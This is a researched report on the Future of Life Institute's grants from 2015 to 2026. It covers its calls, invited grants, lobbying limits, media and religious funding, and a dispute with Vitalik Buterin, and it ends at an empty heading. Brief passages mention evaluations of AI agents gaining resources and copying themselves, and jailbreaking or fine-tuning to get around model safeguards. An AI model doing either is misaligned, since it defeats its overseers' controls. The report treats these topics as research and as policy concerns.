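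The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000, with a deadline of 2 February 2026. FLI suggested eight themes, including some familiar from its other work, such as human extinction and job loss, and some specific to religion, such as a community's right to refuse a technology and how believers should regard attempts to build "an AI god". FLI prioritized projects that could show an effect within a year.

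Every proposal had to identify "red lines", moral limits that AI developers must not cross. Each group could choose its own, but FLI offered a letter from evangelical leaders as an example. The letter supports AI tools that cure diseases and opposes autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. That is roughly FLI's own view, and FLI told applicants to check that their projects fitted its position on AI. A group that welcomed superintelligence on religious grounds would probably have had little chance of funding, which makes the resulting statements weaker as independent evidence of what religious people think.

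Of the 16 projects FLI funded, 11 are Christian, two Muslim, one Hindu and one Jewish, and one is for both Christian and Muslim leaders in Africa. The Christian projects involve evangelical, Catholic, Orthodox, Presbyterian and Latter-day Saint groups. The largest by reach involves a network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries, which would agree on red lines and try to influence global AI governance. Other projects would produce a declaration by Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa, a Hindu consensus statement, and a course at Wheaton College to teach pastors about the dangers of AI companions. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, would cover AI in its podcast and at its conferences.

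FLI has not published the amounts of these grants. It expected most requests to be around $100,000 to $150,000, but 16 grants from a $1.5 million budget can average no more than $94,000. Either FLI cut some budgets or many groups asked for less than expected. FLI planned to notify the winners in May 2026, so it is too early to judge the results, even by its own one-year standard.

### How much research each call asked for

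The development-goals and institutions calls asked for research, and each grant was meant to lead to a paper. FLI judged the institutional designs partly on their originality and potential contribution to knowledge. Applicants to the power-concentration call could propose policy research, software or a new organisation, and FLI judged them on relevance and expected impact. Of the nine projects FLI describes, seven are research or technical work and two are journalism, so the awards leaned further towards research than the call required.

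In the multistakeholder call, research was only a means of educating and activating people. FLI wanted to pressure lawmakers, and the winners include groups that campaign for specific outcomes. The religious call also allowed surveys and academic work, and many of its projects involve teaching or discussion. But it required red lines, so even a project to educate clergy had to start from a moral position on what developers should be forbidden to do.

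FLI's internal organisation changed along the same lines. Its Futures Program, which is about what a good future with AI would look like, ran the three 2024 calls, and its Outreach Program ran the two later ones. FLI's religion initiative had also been part of the Futures Program before the call for religious projects appeared under Outreach.

FLI barred recipients of the religious grants from using the money for lobbying or to support political candidates. The multistakeholder call has no such rule, although one of its projects aims to "drive" legislation on AI and children. US law defines lobbying narrowly, as trying to influence legislation, so a protest against AI companies or a campaign to inform parents usually doesn't count. If FLI earmarked a grant for lobbying, the grant would count toward FLI's own lobbying limit of $1 million a year. FLI could therefore fund a great deal of advocacy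 through these calls, but very little direct work on bills.

Only part of FLI's recent giving went through calls for proposals. The four calls of 2024 and early 2025 cost at most $10.8 million, if the unofficial tally for power concentration is right and the multistakeholder grants stayed within budget. That is about a third of the $34.0 million in grants that FLI recorded for 2024 and 2025. The real share may be lower, because FLI pays longer projects in yearly instalments and may pay some grants from donor-advised funds.

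## Grants by invitation to research, policy and advocacy groups

FLI also lists 38 grants that it made to 32 recipients without an open call between 2021 and 2025. In 2023, more than half of the listed money went to technical research on AI safety. The new recipients in 2025 included a video production company, a think tank on family life and a project for Latter-day Saints. The largest recipient was a news organisation started by FLI's president, and FLI's lists include only the first of the grants it received.

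### The 38 listed grants

The table combines the Future of Life Institute's *2021 Grants* with its lists for later years. The two amounts for 2021 come from FLI's tax return, via Kindora. A dash marks an unconfirmed amount.

| Year | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Improve the News Foundation | General support | $3,250,000 |
| 2021 | The Future Society | General support | $120,000 |
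| 2021 | Wise Ancestors | Pilot of a conservation platform | – |
| 2022 | Wise Ancestors | Launch of the platform | $1,113,685 |
| 2022 | Foresight Institute | Existential Hope, a project on good futures | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | University of Cambridge | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | University of California, Berkeley | AI Policy Hub | $450,000 |
| 2022 | University of Southern California | Advice to screenwriters | $170,000 |
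| 2023 | FAR AI | General support | $1,858,000 |
| 2023 | Alignment Research Center | Tests of dangerous AI abilities | $1,401,000 |
| 2023 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | General support | $769,000 |
| 2023 | University of California, Berkeley | AI Policy Hub | $600,000 |
| 2023 | AI Objectives Institute | Talk to the City and Moral Mirror projects | $500,000 |
| 2023 | Center for Humane Technology | AI policy and messaging | $500,000 |
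| 2023 | Redwood Research | General support | $500,000 |
| 2023 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Services for CHAI | $481,000 |
| 2023 | University of Chicago | Existential Risk Laboratory | $380,000 |
| 2023 | The Future Society | General support | $365,000 |
| 2023 | Ought | General support | $358,000 |
| 2023 | Foresight Institute | Existential Hope and Tech Tree | $290,000 |
| 2023 | Oxford China Policy Lab | General support | $252,000 |
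| 2023 | AI Impacts | General support | $162,000 |
| 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project | Public assemblies on AI | $150,000 |
| 2023 | Center for AI Safety | General support | $22,000 |
| 2024 | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | General support | $1,850,000 |
| 2024 | Federation of American Scientists | AI and global risk | $1,500,000 |
| 2024 | The Elders | Long-view leadership | $294,160 |
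| 2024 | Encode | General support | $250,000 |
| 2024 | Tarbell | Grants to journalists | $150,000 |
| 2024 | University of Virginia | Economics of advanced AI | $109,564 |
| 2025 | IASEAI | General support | $1,950,000 |
| 2025 | Institute for Family Studies | "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" | $550,000 |
| 2025 | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | "Unmasking AI" | $487,000 |
| 2025 | Faith Matters Foundation | Organized Intelligence | $174,000 |
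| 2025 | CARMA | General support | – |
| 2025 | Foresight Institute | Existential Hope | – |
| 2025 | HITRECORD | Digital content on AI | – |
| 2025 | Talos Fellowship | European policy careers | – |

The 33 confirmed amounts add up to $23.0 million. FLI presents each list as a selection, so the lists are incomplete. FLI's 2024 tax return includes at least four more grants that don't seem to come from any call: $365,000 for CHAI, $247,000 to the Foresight Institute for a course on imagining future worlds, $169,000 to Wise Ancestors, and $100,000 to Longview Philanthropy for work on collective action problems.

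The 16 grants that the Future of Life Institute lists for 2023 total $8.59 million, and its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* puts all grants for that year at $9.20 million. The totals are close only by coincidence, because almost all of the $9.20 million went to Lightcone and Improve the News, neither of which is on the 2023 list. That leaves only about $0.6 million for the listed grants, so some other body, most likely the host of a donor-advised fund, must have paid at least $8 million of them.

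The gap is different in 2025, when FLI recorded $26.7 million in grants. The four confirmed awards on the 2025 list total $3.2 million. If the calls on power concentration and multistakeholder engagement cost $10.6 million together, and FLI recorded all of it that year, about $13 million would remain for the four unconfirmed awards, instalments on older projects, and grants FLI has not listed. So the eight listed grants may be a poor guide to what FLI mainly funded in 2025.

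### Technical research

Six groups on the 2023 list mainly do technical AI safety research, compared with none on the 2022 list. They received $4.62 million, most of which went to FAR AI and the Alignment Research Center (ARC). FAR AI runs projects that are too large for a university group and would not be profitable for a company. ARC had a new team, ARC Evals, which tested what advanced AI models could do.

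Redwood Research works on training methods that might still be reliable once AI systems are more capable than the people checking them. It also ran Constellation, an office that several safety organisations shared, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants*. Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. For safety, it wanted to supervise a system's reasoning as well as its answers, because a system trained only on outcomes could learn to reach them in ways nobody wanted. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative provides free services to university groups and used its grant for CHAI at Berkeley. The Center for AI Safety received only $22,000.

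AI Impacts, which forecasts how AI will develop, is a borderline case. The AI Objectives Institute and the Collective Intelligence Project are also partly technical, but they work on collecting people's views and using them to govern AI.

No technical safety group appears on the 2024 list. FLI still funded some of this work that year, including the further $365,000 for CHAI. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* also mentions a funding round for AI hardware, and the Center for AI Safety later won an award through the power-concentration call. But FLI lists no second grant to FAR AI, ARC, Redwood or Ought. A single year of general support is useful to organisations that pay researchers' salaries, but it is hard to plan around.

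FLI gave ARC Evals $1.4 million to find out what danger from misaligned AI would look like and how far away it was, and to create "metrics that labs can make commitments around". In 2023 the team tested AI agents (language models connected to software that lets them act on a computer) on 12 tasks related to whether an AI could gain resources, copy itself to other machines and adapt to obstacles. The agents could complete only the easiest tasks. The team also helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits to stronger safeguards once its models reach a certain level of ability. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. That December the team left ARC and became METR, an independent nonprofit.

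This is close to what FLI asked for, but FLI can take only part of the credit. The team had started before 2023 and had other donors, and there is no public breakdown of how it spent FLI's $1.4 million. The money most likely paid for salaries. The grant probably mattered more than its size suggests because it came when few organisations were testing AI models independently of the companies that built them.

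### Policy groups

FLI's first large policy grants mostly paid for people and training. Berkeley's AI Policy Hub received $1.05 million over two years to train graduate students in policy research and introduce them to policymakers. The University of Chicago's laboratory offered courses and research fellowships, and aimed to create a minor in existential risk.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used support from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to fund a director for five years, and the historian Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023. According to FLI's *2022 Grants*, the centre could not have recruited him without FLI. The same page lists the centre's achievements in 2022, including 24 publications, but these came before Connelly arrived, so they didn't result from his appointment. Few other listed grants have a clear use, as this one does.

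Other early recipients worked more directly on government policy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises governments, mainly in the UK, on extreme risks. The Oxford China Policy Lab studies the dangers of competition between the US and China. The Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 for policy work and for "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community", which presumably means helping groups concerned about existential risk communicate a consistent message.

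FLI's website describes both of its grants to The Future Society, whose stated mission is to align AI through better governance, as "general support". But on its tax return, FLI gave the purpose of the $120,000 from 2021 as "advocacy around the EU AI Act". FLI was also trying to influence the Act itself, and in August 2021 it submitted recommendations on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as GPT-3 that people can use for many tasks. Slovenia, which then chaired the negotiations between member states, proposed leaving these systems out of the law, but in May 2022 France proposed requirements for their developers. FLI says it played an "instrumental role" in this change. Many others were lobbying too, so it is unclear how much FLI or The Future Society contributed.

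FLI also worked closely with Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, around the time it gave the group $250,000. Both belonged to the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, which wanted everyone involved in making and spreading deepfakes, including the developers of the AI models, to be legally liable. The campaign also supported SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026). The governor vetoed the bill.

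IASEAI received $3.8 million in two years, more than any other recipient except Improve the News. It is a membership organisation for people working on safe and ethical AI. Its founders include Stuart Russell, who won the largest project grant in FLI's 2015 round. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records the second grant as $1.95 million, again for general support. The money could pay for research, policy work or building a professional community.

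FLI's tax return reports smaller amounts than its website for two 2024 grants. According to Grantable, the return lists $1.5 million for IASEAI, compared with $1.85 million on the website, and $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compared with $1.5 million. The amounts probably differ because of timing. The FAS project was due to last 18 months, so FLI would have recorded the second half of that grant in 2025.

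The other grants of 2024 were smaller. The Elders, a group of former world leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, worked with FLI on an open letter about AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Nearly 4,000 people signed it. The University of Virginia's grant funded Anton Korinek's research on how advanced AI would affect the economy.

In 2025 FLI added two more policy organisations. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) researches ways to reduce AI risks and promotes its findings. The Talos Fellowship helps people start careers in European AI policy, much as Berkeley's hub does in the US.

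### What the Federation of American Scientists planned

Manhattan Project scientists who wanted experts to have a voice in nuclear policy founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 1945. FAS announced FLI's grant in September 2024 and planned to study how AI affects nuclear deterrence, biological engineering, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity. Its staff would hold workshops for experts and officials, appoint fellows, commission research and run "policy sprints", short programmes for developing policy proposals. The project would end with a global summit in Washington in 2026.

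The plan is more specific than anything FLI has published about its general-support grants, so outsiders can check whether FAS carried it out. Whether the summit took place is unconfirmed. Any influence on policy will be harder to judge, because officials at a private workshop rarely say afterwards what changed their minds. FAS already had a programme on global risk and long experience with nuclear weapons, so FLI was mainly paying an established organisation to add AI to its work, and some of that work might have happened without the grant.

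### How much lobbying a grant can pay for

US charities can lobby, but not without limit. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, and the law gives no percentage. A charity can choose a more exact test under section 501(h) of the tax code. It may then spend on lobbying up to:

- 20% of its first $500,000 of yearly spending on its charitable purposes
- 15% of the next $500,000
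- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of anything above that, until the total limit reaches $1 million

A charity reaches the $1 million limit when it spends about $17 million. FLI's spokesperson has given $1 million as its limit, so FLI presumably uses this test. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, so it could use only about 2% of that for lobbying. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that repeatedly exceeds it can lose its tax exemption.

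The test defines lobbying narrowly. Direct lobbying means telling legislators, their staff, or other officials who help write a law what to do about specific legislation. Grassroots lobbying means urging the public to contact them about it. FLI can spend at most $250,000 on grassroots lobbying, a quarter of its total limit. Balanced research on a bill usually doesn't count as lobbying, even if it reaches a conclusion, and neither do comments to an agency on its regulations. FAS could therefore brief officials on AI and nuclear weapons all year without lobbying in the legal sense.

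When one charity gives another a grant for general support, the money doesn't count towards the funder's lobbying limit. If the recipient spends it on lobbying, that counts towards the recipient's own limit. The funder has to count the grant only if it earmarks the money for lobbying. When a charity funds a non-charity that may lobby without limit, it has to either restrict the money to uses other than lobbying or count some or all of it as lobbying.

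Because of these rules, a large funder can legally support far more lobbying than it could do itself. A charity that spends $1 million a year can use up to $175,000 of it for lobbying, so ten such charities could together spend $1.75 million, well above FLI's limit. FLI's grantees don't necessarily lobby that much, but FLI's own limit is a weak guide to how much lobbying its money supports.

The 2021 grant for advocacy on the EU AI Act comes closest to earmarked lobbying. The US tax authority treats foreign laws as legislation, so any part of the $120,000 that FLI set aside for lobbying EU legislators would count as lobbying. Even the full amount would have been well below FLI's lobbying limit that year. FLI's own staff for advocacy in the EU and the US cost about $660,000 in 2022, and some of their work would not have been lobbying.

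Charities may not support or oppose candidates for public office at all, and a funder can't avoid this rule by giving someone else a grant to do so.

### Journalism

Tarbell, a nonprofit that trains and funds journalists who cover AI, used FLI's $150,000 for grants to established reporters, who could propose stories on AI companies, the harms of AI, or lobbying over AI policy. As with its award to CalMatters, FLI was helping to pay for coverage of a debate it takes part in.

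The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* criticises this kind of funding and lists FLI among Tarbell's donors. It describes FLI as "itself funded by Open Philanthropy", which is misleading because almost all of FLI's money since 2021 comes from Buterin's gift. Its broader concern is reasonable, because a funder can influence coverage without interfering in individual articles. Newsrooms short of money will cover a subject more if someone pays for it.

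The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom in London, received a larger grant in 2025 for "Unmasking AI", a series of investigations into AI companies and their relationship with governments. The Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) gives the amount as $487,000 and says FLI has no editorial control, which protects the reporters from interference with individual stories. But the project's stated goals include "influencing policy and regulatory changes in AI", so FLI chose a project that started from the view that some change was necessary.

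### Films, families and faith

The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* includes three projects that try to reach the public through entertainment, family life or religion. HITRECORD, a film and television production company founded by the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, would make digital content about the opportunities and risks of AI.

The Institute for Family Studies, a US think tank influential among conservatives, received $550,000 for "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", a project to guide AI development so that it protects families. The Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) says the think tank's research on marriage, parenting and children's well-being gets attention "from across the ideological spectrum". FLI's earlier policy grantees were mostly universities, AI policy organisations and groups close to effective altruism, so this grant gave FLI an ally with much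 better access to Republican politicians than they had.

Organized Intelligence received $174,000 through the Faith Matters Foundation. FLI has described it as a "faith-informed initiative" based in Utah that brings together "global voices". In *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026), FLI says more specifically that the project brings together Latter-day Saints to discuss AI in light of their own doctrines. The grant was an early example of the religious funding that FLI opened to all faiths in a later call.

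FLI had already tried to reach the public through storytelling in 2022, when it gave the University of Southern California $170,000 for Hollywood, Health & Society, a programme that provides screenwriters with accurate information for their plots. FLI wanted it to cover nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and hopeful futures with AI. FLI and the programme also ran a contest for television scripts about a better future, which drew nearly 100 entries. The winner was a murder mystery set in a small utopian town in Pennsylvania.

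In 2025, FLI also began funding groups with their own audiences, such as religious and family organisations. These groups can keep speaking directly to their supporters, whereas a screenwriter who takes advice on AI may not use it. The grants may therefore have a longer effect if the groups remain interested in AI after the money runs out.

### Improve the News

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, founded the Improve the News Foundation, whose news website is now called Verity. For each story, the site separates the facts that different outlets agree on from their competing interpretations. The site's connection to FLI's mission is indirect, but FLI's June 2021 programme included reducing conflict between countries, and one of its examples was nationalism fed by biased media.

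FLI gave the foundation $3.25 million in 2021, $2.95 million in 2022 and $2.1 million in 2023. The foundation was not among FLI's ten largest recipients in 2024, but Lightcone gave it another $8.0 million, probably in 2023 and 2024. The total is about $16.3 million, nearly as much as the $16.5 million for all 27 grants FLI lists for 2022 to 2024.

The lists on FLI's website include only the $3.25 million from 2021. They omit about $13 million for an organisation that FLI's president founded, though FLI's public tax returns show its share of that money. FLI presents the lists as selections, but it is hard to see why a selection of its 2022 grants would include $170,000 for advice to screenwriters and leave out $2.95 million for a news site.

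The size of these grants does not show that anyone acted improperly. A charity may fund another charity that its president started, as long as the money serves a charitable purpose. Normally the president would disclose the connection and leave the decision to the other directors. Whether Tegmark did so is unconfirmed. Outside scrutiny matters more here than for most of FLI's grants, because the recipient did not have to compete openly for the money and FLI has published no evaluation of what Verity achieved. A useful evaluation would start with how many people read Verity and whether it changes how they judge the news.

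### Wise Ancestors

Wise Ancestors is the only grantee on the lists that works on conservation. It supports projects that sequence the genomes of threatened species and store samples of their cells or tissue. Local and Indigenous communities help design the projects and share in any benefits, which can include regaining control of land. The organisation uses an online platform to divide this work into "Conservation Challenges" that donors can fund.

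FLI paid for a pilot in 2021, gave $1.11 million to launch the platform in 2022, and added $169,000 in 2024. The two later grants total $1.28 million, more than the known amounts FLI lists for Encode, Tarbell, The Elders, Talos and the University of Virginia combined.

FLI hasn't explained how the project fits its work on extreme risks. The best case for the project is that it serves the positive half of FLI's mission, to use powerful technology for the benefit of life. Cheap genome sequencing is a powerful technology, and FLI does not limit "life" to people. But losing one species is not the kind of global catastrophe FLI usually tries to prevent, and conservation has many other funders. FLI is also closely connected to the organisation, whose board includes Anthony Aguirre.

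## Did the institute turn from research to advocacy?

In March 2026 Vitalik Buterin said that FLI had moved away from the plans he supported in 2021 and towards political campaigning. FLI's awards partly support his claim. Up to 36 of its 47 awards in 2015 and 2018 were for technical research, compared with three of the 87 since 2024. But FLI still gives more to technical research in an average year than it did before the 2021 endowment, and its total grantmaking has grown along with its campaigning.

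### Buterin's case

Buterin criticised FLI in a post on X on 13 March. According to the extracts in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, FLI had shown him a "comprehensive roadmap" before he gave the money. The roadmap covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, work for peace, and "epistemics", by which he means helping people find out what is true when others are trying to mislead them. He thinks FLI has since turned to cultural and political action. He doesn't claim that FLI broke an agreement, and the gift had no conditions.

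His larger worry is that a well-funded, coordinated political campaign can provoke a backlash, or lead to solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", whatever its organisers intended.

Buterin's example is biosafety, where he says FLI has mainly tried to get safeguards built into AI models and biological synthesis machines to stop them from making anything dangerous. People can get around such safeguards by jailbreaking a model (tricking it into ignoring its rules) or fine-tuning it (training it further). Buterin fears that people who rely entirely on these safeguards will then want stricter controls. They might ban open-source AI, then support one "good-guy AI company" and stop anyone else from catching up, which would give everyone outside the arrangement a reason to fight it.

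Buterin would rather fund technology that helps people defend themselves. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* puts his recent funding for secure hardware and related systems at about $40 million. He also praised part of FLI's campaigning, calling the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement FLI supports about keeping people in charge of AI, a "very good philosophical path forward".

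### FLI's case

Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, replied that it also supports work on coordination, epistemics, secure chips and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification). His reply is a better response to the charge that FLI dropped the roadmap than to the charge that its political work has grown.

According to CryptoPotato's summary of his post, Buterin understood FLI to have made the change because the approach of AGI had made the situation different from 2021, and because FLI needed to counter the large AI companies' lobbying money.

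Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's five directors, had made the more basic argument in 2023 that safety research will not be ready in time. If he is right, another research grant is worth little unless something also slows AI development, and no single company can slow its competitors. That is a good argument for spending more on policy but a weaker one for spending less on research, because a delay only helps if researchers use it.

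Tallinn's view differs greatly from the one on the Future of Life Institute's grantmaking page, where FLI still says that the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to support safety research. The text is probably left over from FLI's early years. In it, FLI also argues that the research should start right away because it may take decades. On that estimate, someone who expects AGI within a few years has reason to doubt that the research can be finished first.

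FLI also argues that its advocacy is small compared with that of the technology companies, and in total spending this is clearly true. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections) and similar groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). FLI spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025. The donors include Anthropic, which has supported some AI laws that other developers opposed, so not all of the $180 million went to the same side.

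Money is only a rough guide to influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million and finds that, in races where the money could have made a difference, most of it went to candidates who lost. FLI's ads also differ from the companies' election spending because FLI is a charity and can't support candidates.

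### How 180 awards divide

FLI has published 180 awards since 2015, counting each fellow as one. The table sorts them by what the recipient planned to do with the money or, for general support, by the recipient's main activity. Every award has only one category:

- Technical research covers research and engineering on AI systems.
- Other research covers every other subject, from nuclear winter to tax policy.
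- Policy and advocacy covers attempts to advise or put pressure on governments and companies.
- Media and public engagement covers journalism, entertainment and work with the public or particular communities.
- Training covers fellowships, courses, workshops and professional associations.

The table leaves out transfers to related organisations and donor-advised funds, grants that appear only in tax returns, and the AI hardware round. It includes only confirmed amounts, except in the first column, where the split between the two kinds of research is an estimate.

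| Category | 2015 and 2018 | 2021–2023 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | up to 36 ($6.3 million) | 6 ($4.6 million) | 3 ($1.7 million) |
| Other research | at least 7 ($2.0 million) | 15 ($4.7 million) | 21 ($0.6 million) |
| Policy and advocacy | 0 | 4 ($1.8 million) | 11 ($2.8 million) |
| Media and public engagement | 0 | 4 ($4.7 million) | 31 ($1.2 million) |
| Training | 4 ($0.4 million) | 15 ($1.4 million) | 17 ($3.8 million) |
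| Conservation, or no description | 0 | 2 ($1.1 million) | 4 (unconfirmed) |
| All | 47 ($8.7 million) | 46 ($18.3 million) | 87 ($10.0 million) |

The figure of 36 is a maximum because it includes every project from the first two rounds that isn't clearly about law, economics, governance or forecasting. The counts in the last column are more reliable than the dollar totals, since only 30 of the 87 awards have a confirmed amount. Advocacy and public engagement are also hard to separate. About six of the 14 multistakeholder projects seem closer to advocacy and eight to engagement, but someone else could easily divide them differently.

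Adding the two categories together is safer. Policy, advocacy, media and public engagement account for none of the early awards, eight of the 46 from 2021 to 2023, and 42 of the 87 since then. The change is smaller in money than in number of awards, because 16 of the 42 are religious grants that average at most $94,000.

The Future of Life Institute has changed its rules for grantees to suit the new recipients. It now requires grantees to work "peacefully and lawfully" and refuses to fund anyone who engages in or incites violence. A funder might need to state these conditions to protest groups, but hardly to computer science departments.

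### Awards that could go elsewhere

The results depend most on how the 21 technical fellows are classified. They are in the training category because FLI paid for their education and left their projects largely to them and their advisers. But they do technical research, so their awards could reasonably be counted in that category instead. Technical research would then account for 18 of the 46 awards from 2021 to 2023 (39%) and 12 of the 87 since (14%), still far below the 77% of the early rounds.

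The $1.4 million for ARC Evals is hard to classify for another reason. The team ran experiments on AI models, but FLI wanted companies to base commitments on the results. The grant counts as technical research because the rule classifies grants by the recipient's work, not the funder's purpose. Without it, the technical total for 2023 would be 30% lower. The same rule would put a database of political deepfakes under other research, even though FLI has campaigned for a ban on deepfakes. Purdue University names FLI as the funder of that project, but it isn't among FLI's listed invited grants.

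OpenMined's $1.66 million grant is for engineering, but that work concerns how AI companies access and pay for publishers' data. A stricter definition of technical safety research would exclude it, leaving no confirmed money for such research on the lists since 2024. The Center for AI Safety's award would still qualify, but its amount is unconfirmed.

All of the confirmed training money since 2024 went to IASEAI, in two grants totalling $3.8 million. They are counted as training because IASEAI is a membership organisation for people in the field, but both were for general support, so IASEAI could also have spent them on research or policy work. If it spent them mainly on policy, the confirmed amount for policy and advocacy since 2024 would more than double, to $6.6 million.

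### Technical funding in dollars and as a share

FLI's technical funding is higher in dollars than before the gift but lower than in 2023. FLI gave at most $6.3 million in the two early rounds, or about $1 million a year from 2015 to 2020. Since 2021 it has given about $7 million to $8 million in technical grants. That includes the grants to six groups in 2023, a $365,000 grant to CHAI listed in the 2024 tax return, and the three technical awards from the power-concentration call (assuming the two without confirmed amounts were between $100,000 and $500,000 each). The technical fellowships add an estimated $4.1–5.7 million in commitments. Together, the grants and fellowships come to roughly $2 million a year, about twice the earlier rate. Inflation explains some of the increase but not most of it.

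FLI's funding for technical groups has clearly fallen since 2023. It gave them $4.62 million that year and about half as much in 2025, when its three technical awards totaled between $1.9 million and $2.7 million. The 2025 total would be far lower without OpenMined, while counting FLI's hardware round with the Survival and Flourishing Fund would make the fall smaller. It is hard to tell from so few years whether 2023 was typical or exceptional.

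Technical research fell much further as a share of FLI's awards. It made up as much as 72% of the money in the early rounds and about a quarter of the confirmed money from 2021 to 2023, not counting the fellowships. Too many amounts are missing since 2024 to calculate the share directly. The total for those years is about $20 million if it includes the unofficial tally for power concentration and the full budgets of the multistakeholder and religious calls, and technical research would be 9–14% of that.

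This decline looks larger than it was because it is measured from FLI's first two rounds, which were competitions for AI research that a campaign group could not have won. FLI had also been doing outreach itself all along. When Open Philanthropy gave it a grant in 2016, it described FLI as a "research and outreach organization". After the 2021 gift, FLI began paying other people to do outreach as well.

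### The growth of FLI's own campaigns

FLI's spending on its own campaigning has overtaken its funding for technical research. In 2023 it awarded $4.6 million for technical research and spent $1.0 million on marketing and communications. In 2025 it spent two to three times as much on marketing and communications as it awarded for technical research.

FLI's campaigning probably grew faster than its grantmaking as a whole between 2023 and 2025, though in 2025 it still cost far less. Spending on marketing grew almost sixfold. Grants to outsiders grew about tenfold in FLI's accounts, but the accounts leave out at least $8 million of the grants FLI listed for 2023. With those included, the grants grew only about two and a half times.

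The gap may close in 2026. In February, FLI launched an $8 million advertising campaign called Protect What's Human (Combs 2026, *'Protect what's human'*). That is more than it spent on all marketing in 2025 or on all grants in 2024. One of the 60-second ads is about whether the next generation will still grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates. Another is a tribute to the workers who built America and ends with a call to "regulate AI". Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign.

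The ads, as Combs quotes them, mention no bill and don't ask viewers to contact a legislator, so they probably wouldn't count towards FLI's limit on grassroots lobbying.

A few months before the ads, FLI had gathered signatures from hundreds of politicians, business leaders, technology experts and celebrities on a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The signatories ranged from Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, to Steve Bannon. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whose company HITRECORD received an FLI grant in 2025, also signed. On its home page, FLI now says it is "fighting for a human future" and lists three of its four recent projects under communications. The fourth, an index that grades AI companies on safety, is listed under policy and research.

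Some of FLI's advocacy is meant to produce research. InfluenceWatch lists higher federal spending on AI safety research among FLI's lobbying aims. Even an extra $20 million a year from Congress would exceed everything FLI has given to technical research since 2015. Someone who cares only about research could therefore still prefer that FLI lobby, provided the lobbying works. FLI also intends to keep making grants. In its annual report for 2024, it calls the field underfunded and sees "significant potential" to expand its grants.

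### Which objections hold up

Buterin is right that FLI's programme became narrower, but FLI funded some parts of his roadmap more than others. Since the gift, it has run no call on biological risk, and none of its listed invited grants is mainly about it. It made one round of ten awards on nuclear war, and has since funded work on the subject only in connection with AI. It still supports work for peace on a small scale, through the US-China fellowships and a dialogue on military AI. Epistemics received by far the most money of these areas, because of the large grants to Improve the News. FLI can fairly say that it kept this part of the plan, though most of the money went to an organisation that its own president had started.

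Of the four kinds of work Aguirre named, formal verification is the hardest to find in the awards. The clearest example, André Platzer's grant for verifying AI that controls physical machinery, dates from 2015. Secure chips, another of the four, fit the later hardware round.

Some of the evidence for Buterin's point about safeguards came from FLI's own fellowship programme, in the 2023 paper on jailbreaking GPT-4 that Stephen Casper co-wrote. FLI seems to take the problem seriously, since its award to the Center for AI Safety is for safeguards that survive retraining. But weak safeguards are a poor argument against political action in general, because a law that makes developers liable for harm, or a treaty that limits the largest training runs, doesn't depend on a model refusing requests.

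Those measures have a different problem, closer to what Buterin means by "authoritarian". Enforcing a limit on training would probably require governments to monitor who owns large numbers of chips and what they run on them. InfluenceWatch also cites critics who think FLI's proposed limits on open-source models would protect the biggest companies from start-ups. FLI has spent several million dollars on studying and countering concentrated power, so it is surely aware of the danger. But it has also paid for designs in which one international project would build the world's only AGI, and it has not explained how a ban on superintelligence could be strict enough to work without giving its enforcers too much power. Nobody can yet test the chain of events Buterin forecasts, from weak safeguards to a single dominant company, but the worry behind it is reasonable, and neither Aguirre's reply nor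 the award record resolves it.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, worries about how funders like FLI influence regulators. FLI's comparison with the technology companies doesn't settle this, because regulators expect companies to argue for their own interests and may treat a charity or a church group as more neutral. FLI's newer grants strengthen the concern, because an official could hear similar warnings from a think tank on family life, a youth organisation and a network of churches without realising that all three have received FLI money. FLI publishes most of its recipients' names, so officials can check, but they would have to think of doing so. The religious grants are the most questionable, because applicants had to ensure that their projects fitted FLI's position on AI.

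InfluenceWatch reports that some scientists accuse FLI of putting distant threats ahead of immediate ones such as job losses. That was a fair description of the grants up to 2023, most of which addressed AI safety, nuclear war or other extreme risks. The objection has become weaker since then, because FLI has funded projects with trade unions, voice actors and parents, as well as studies of AI in maternal health care in Africa.

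## Comparison with Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

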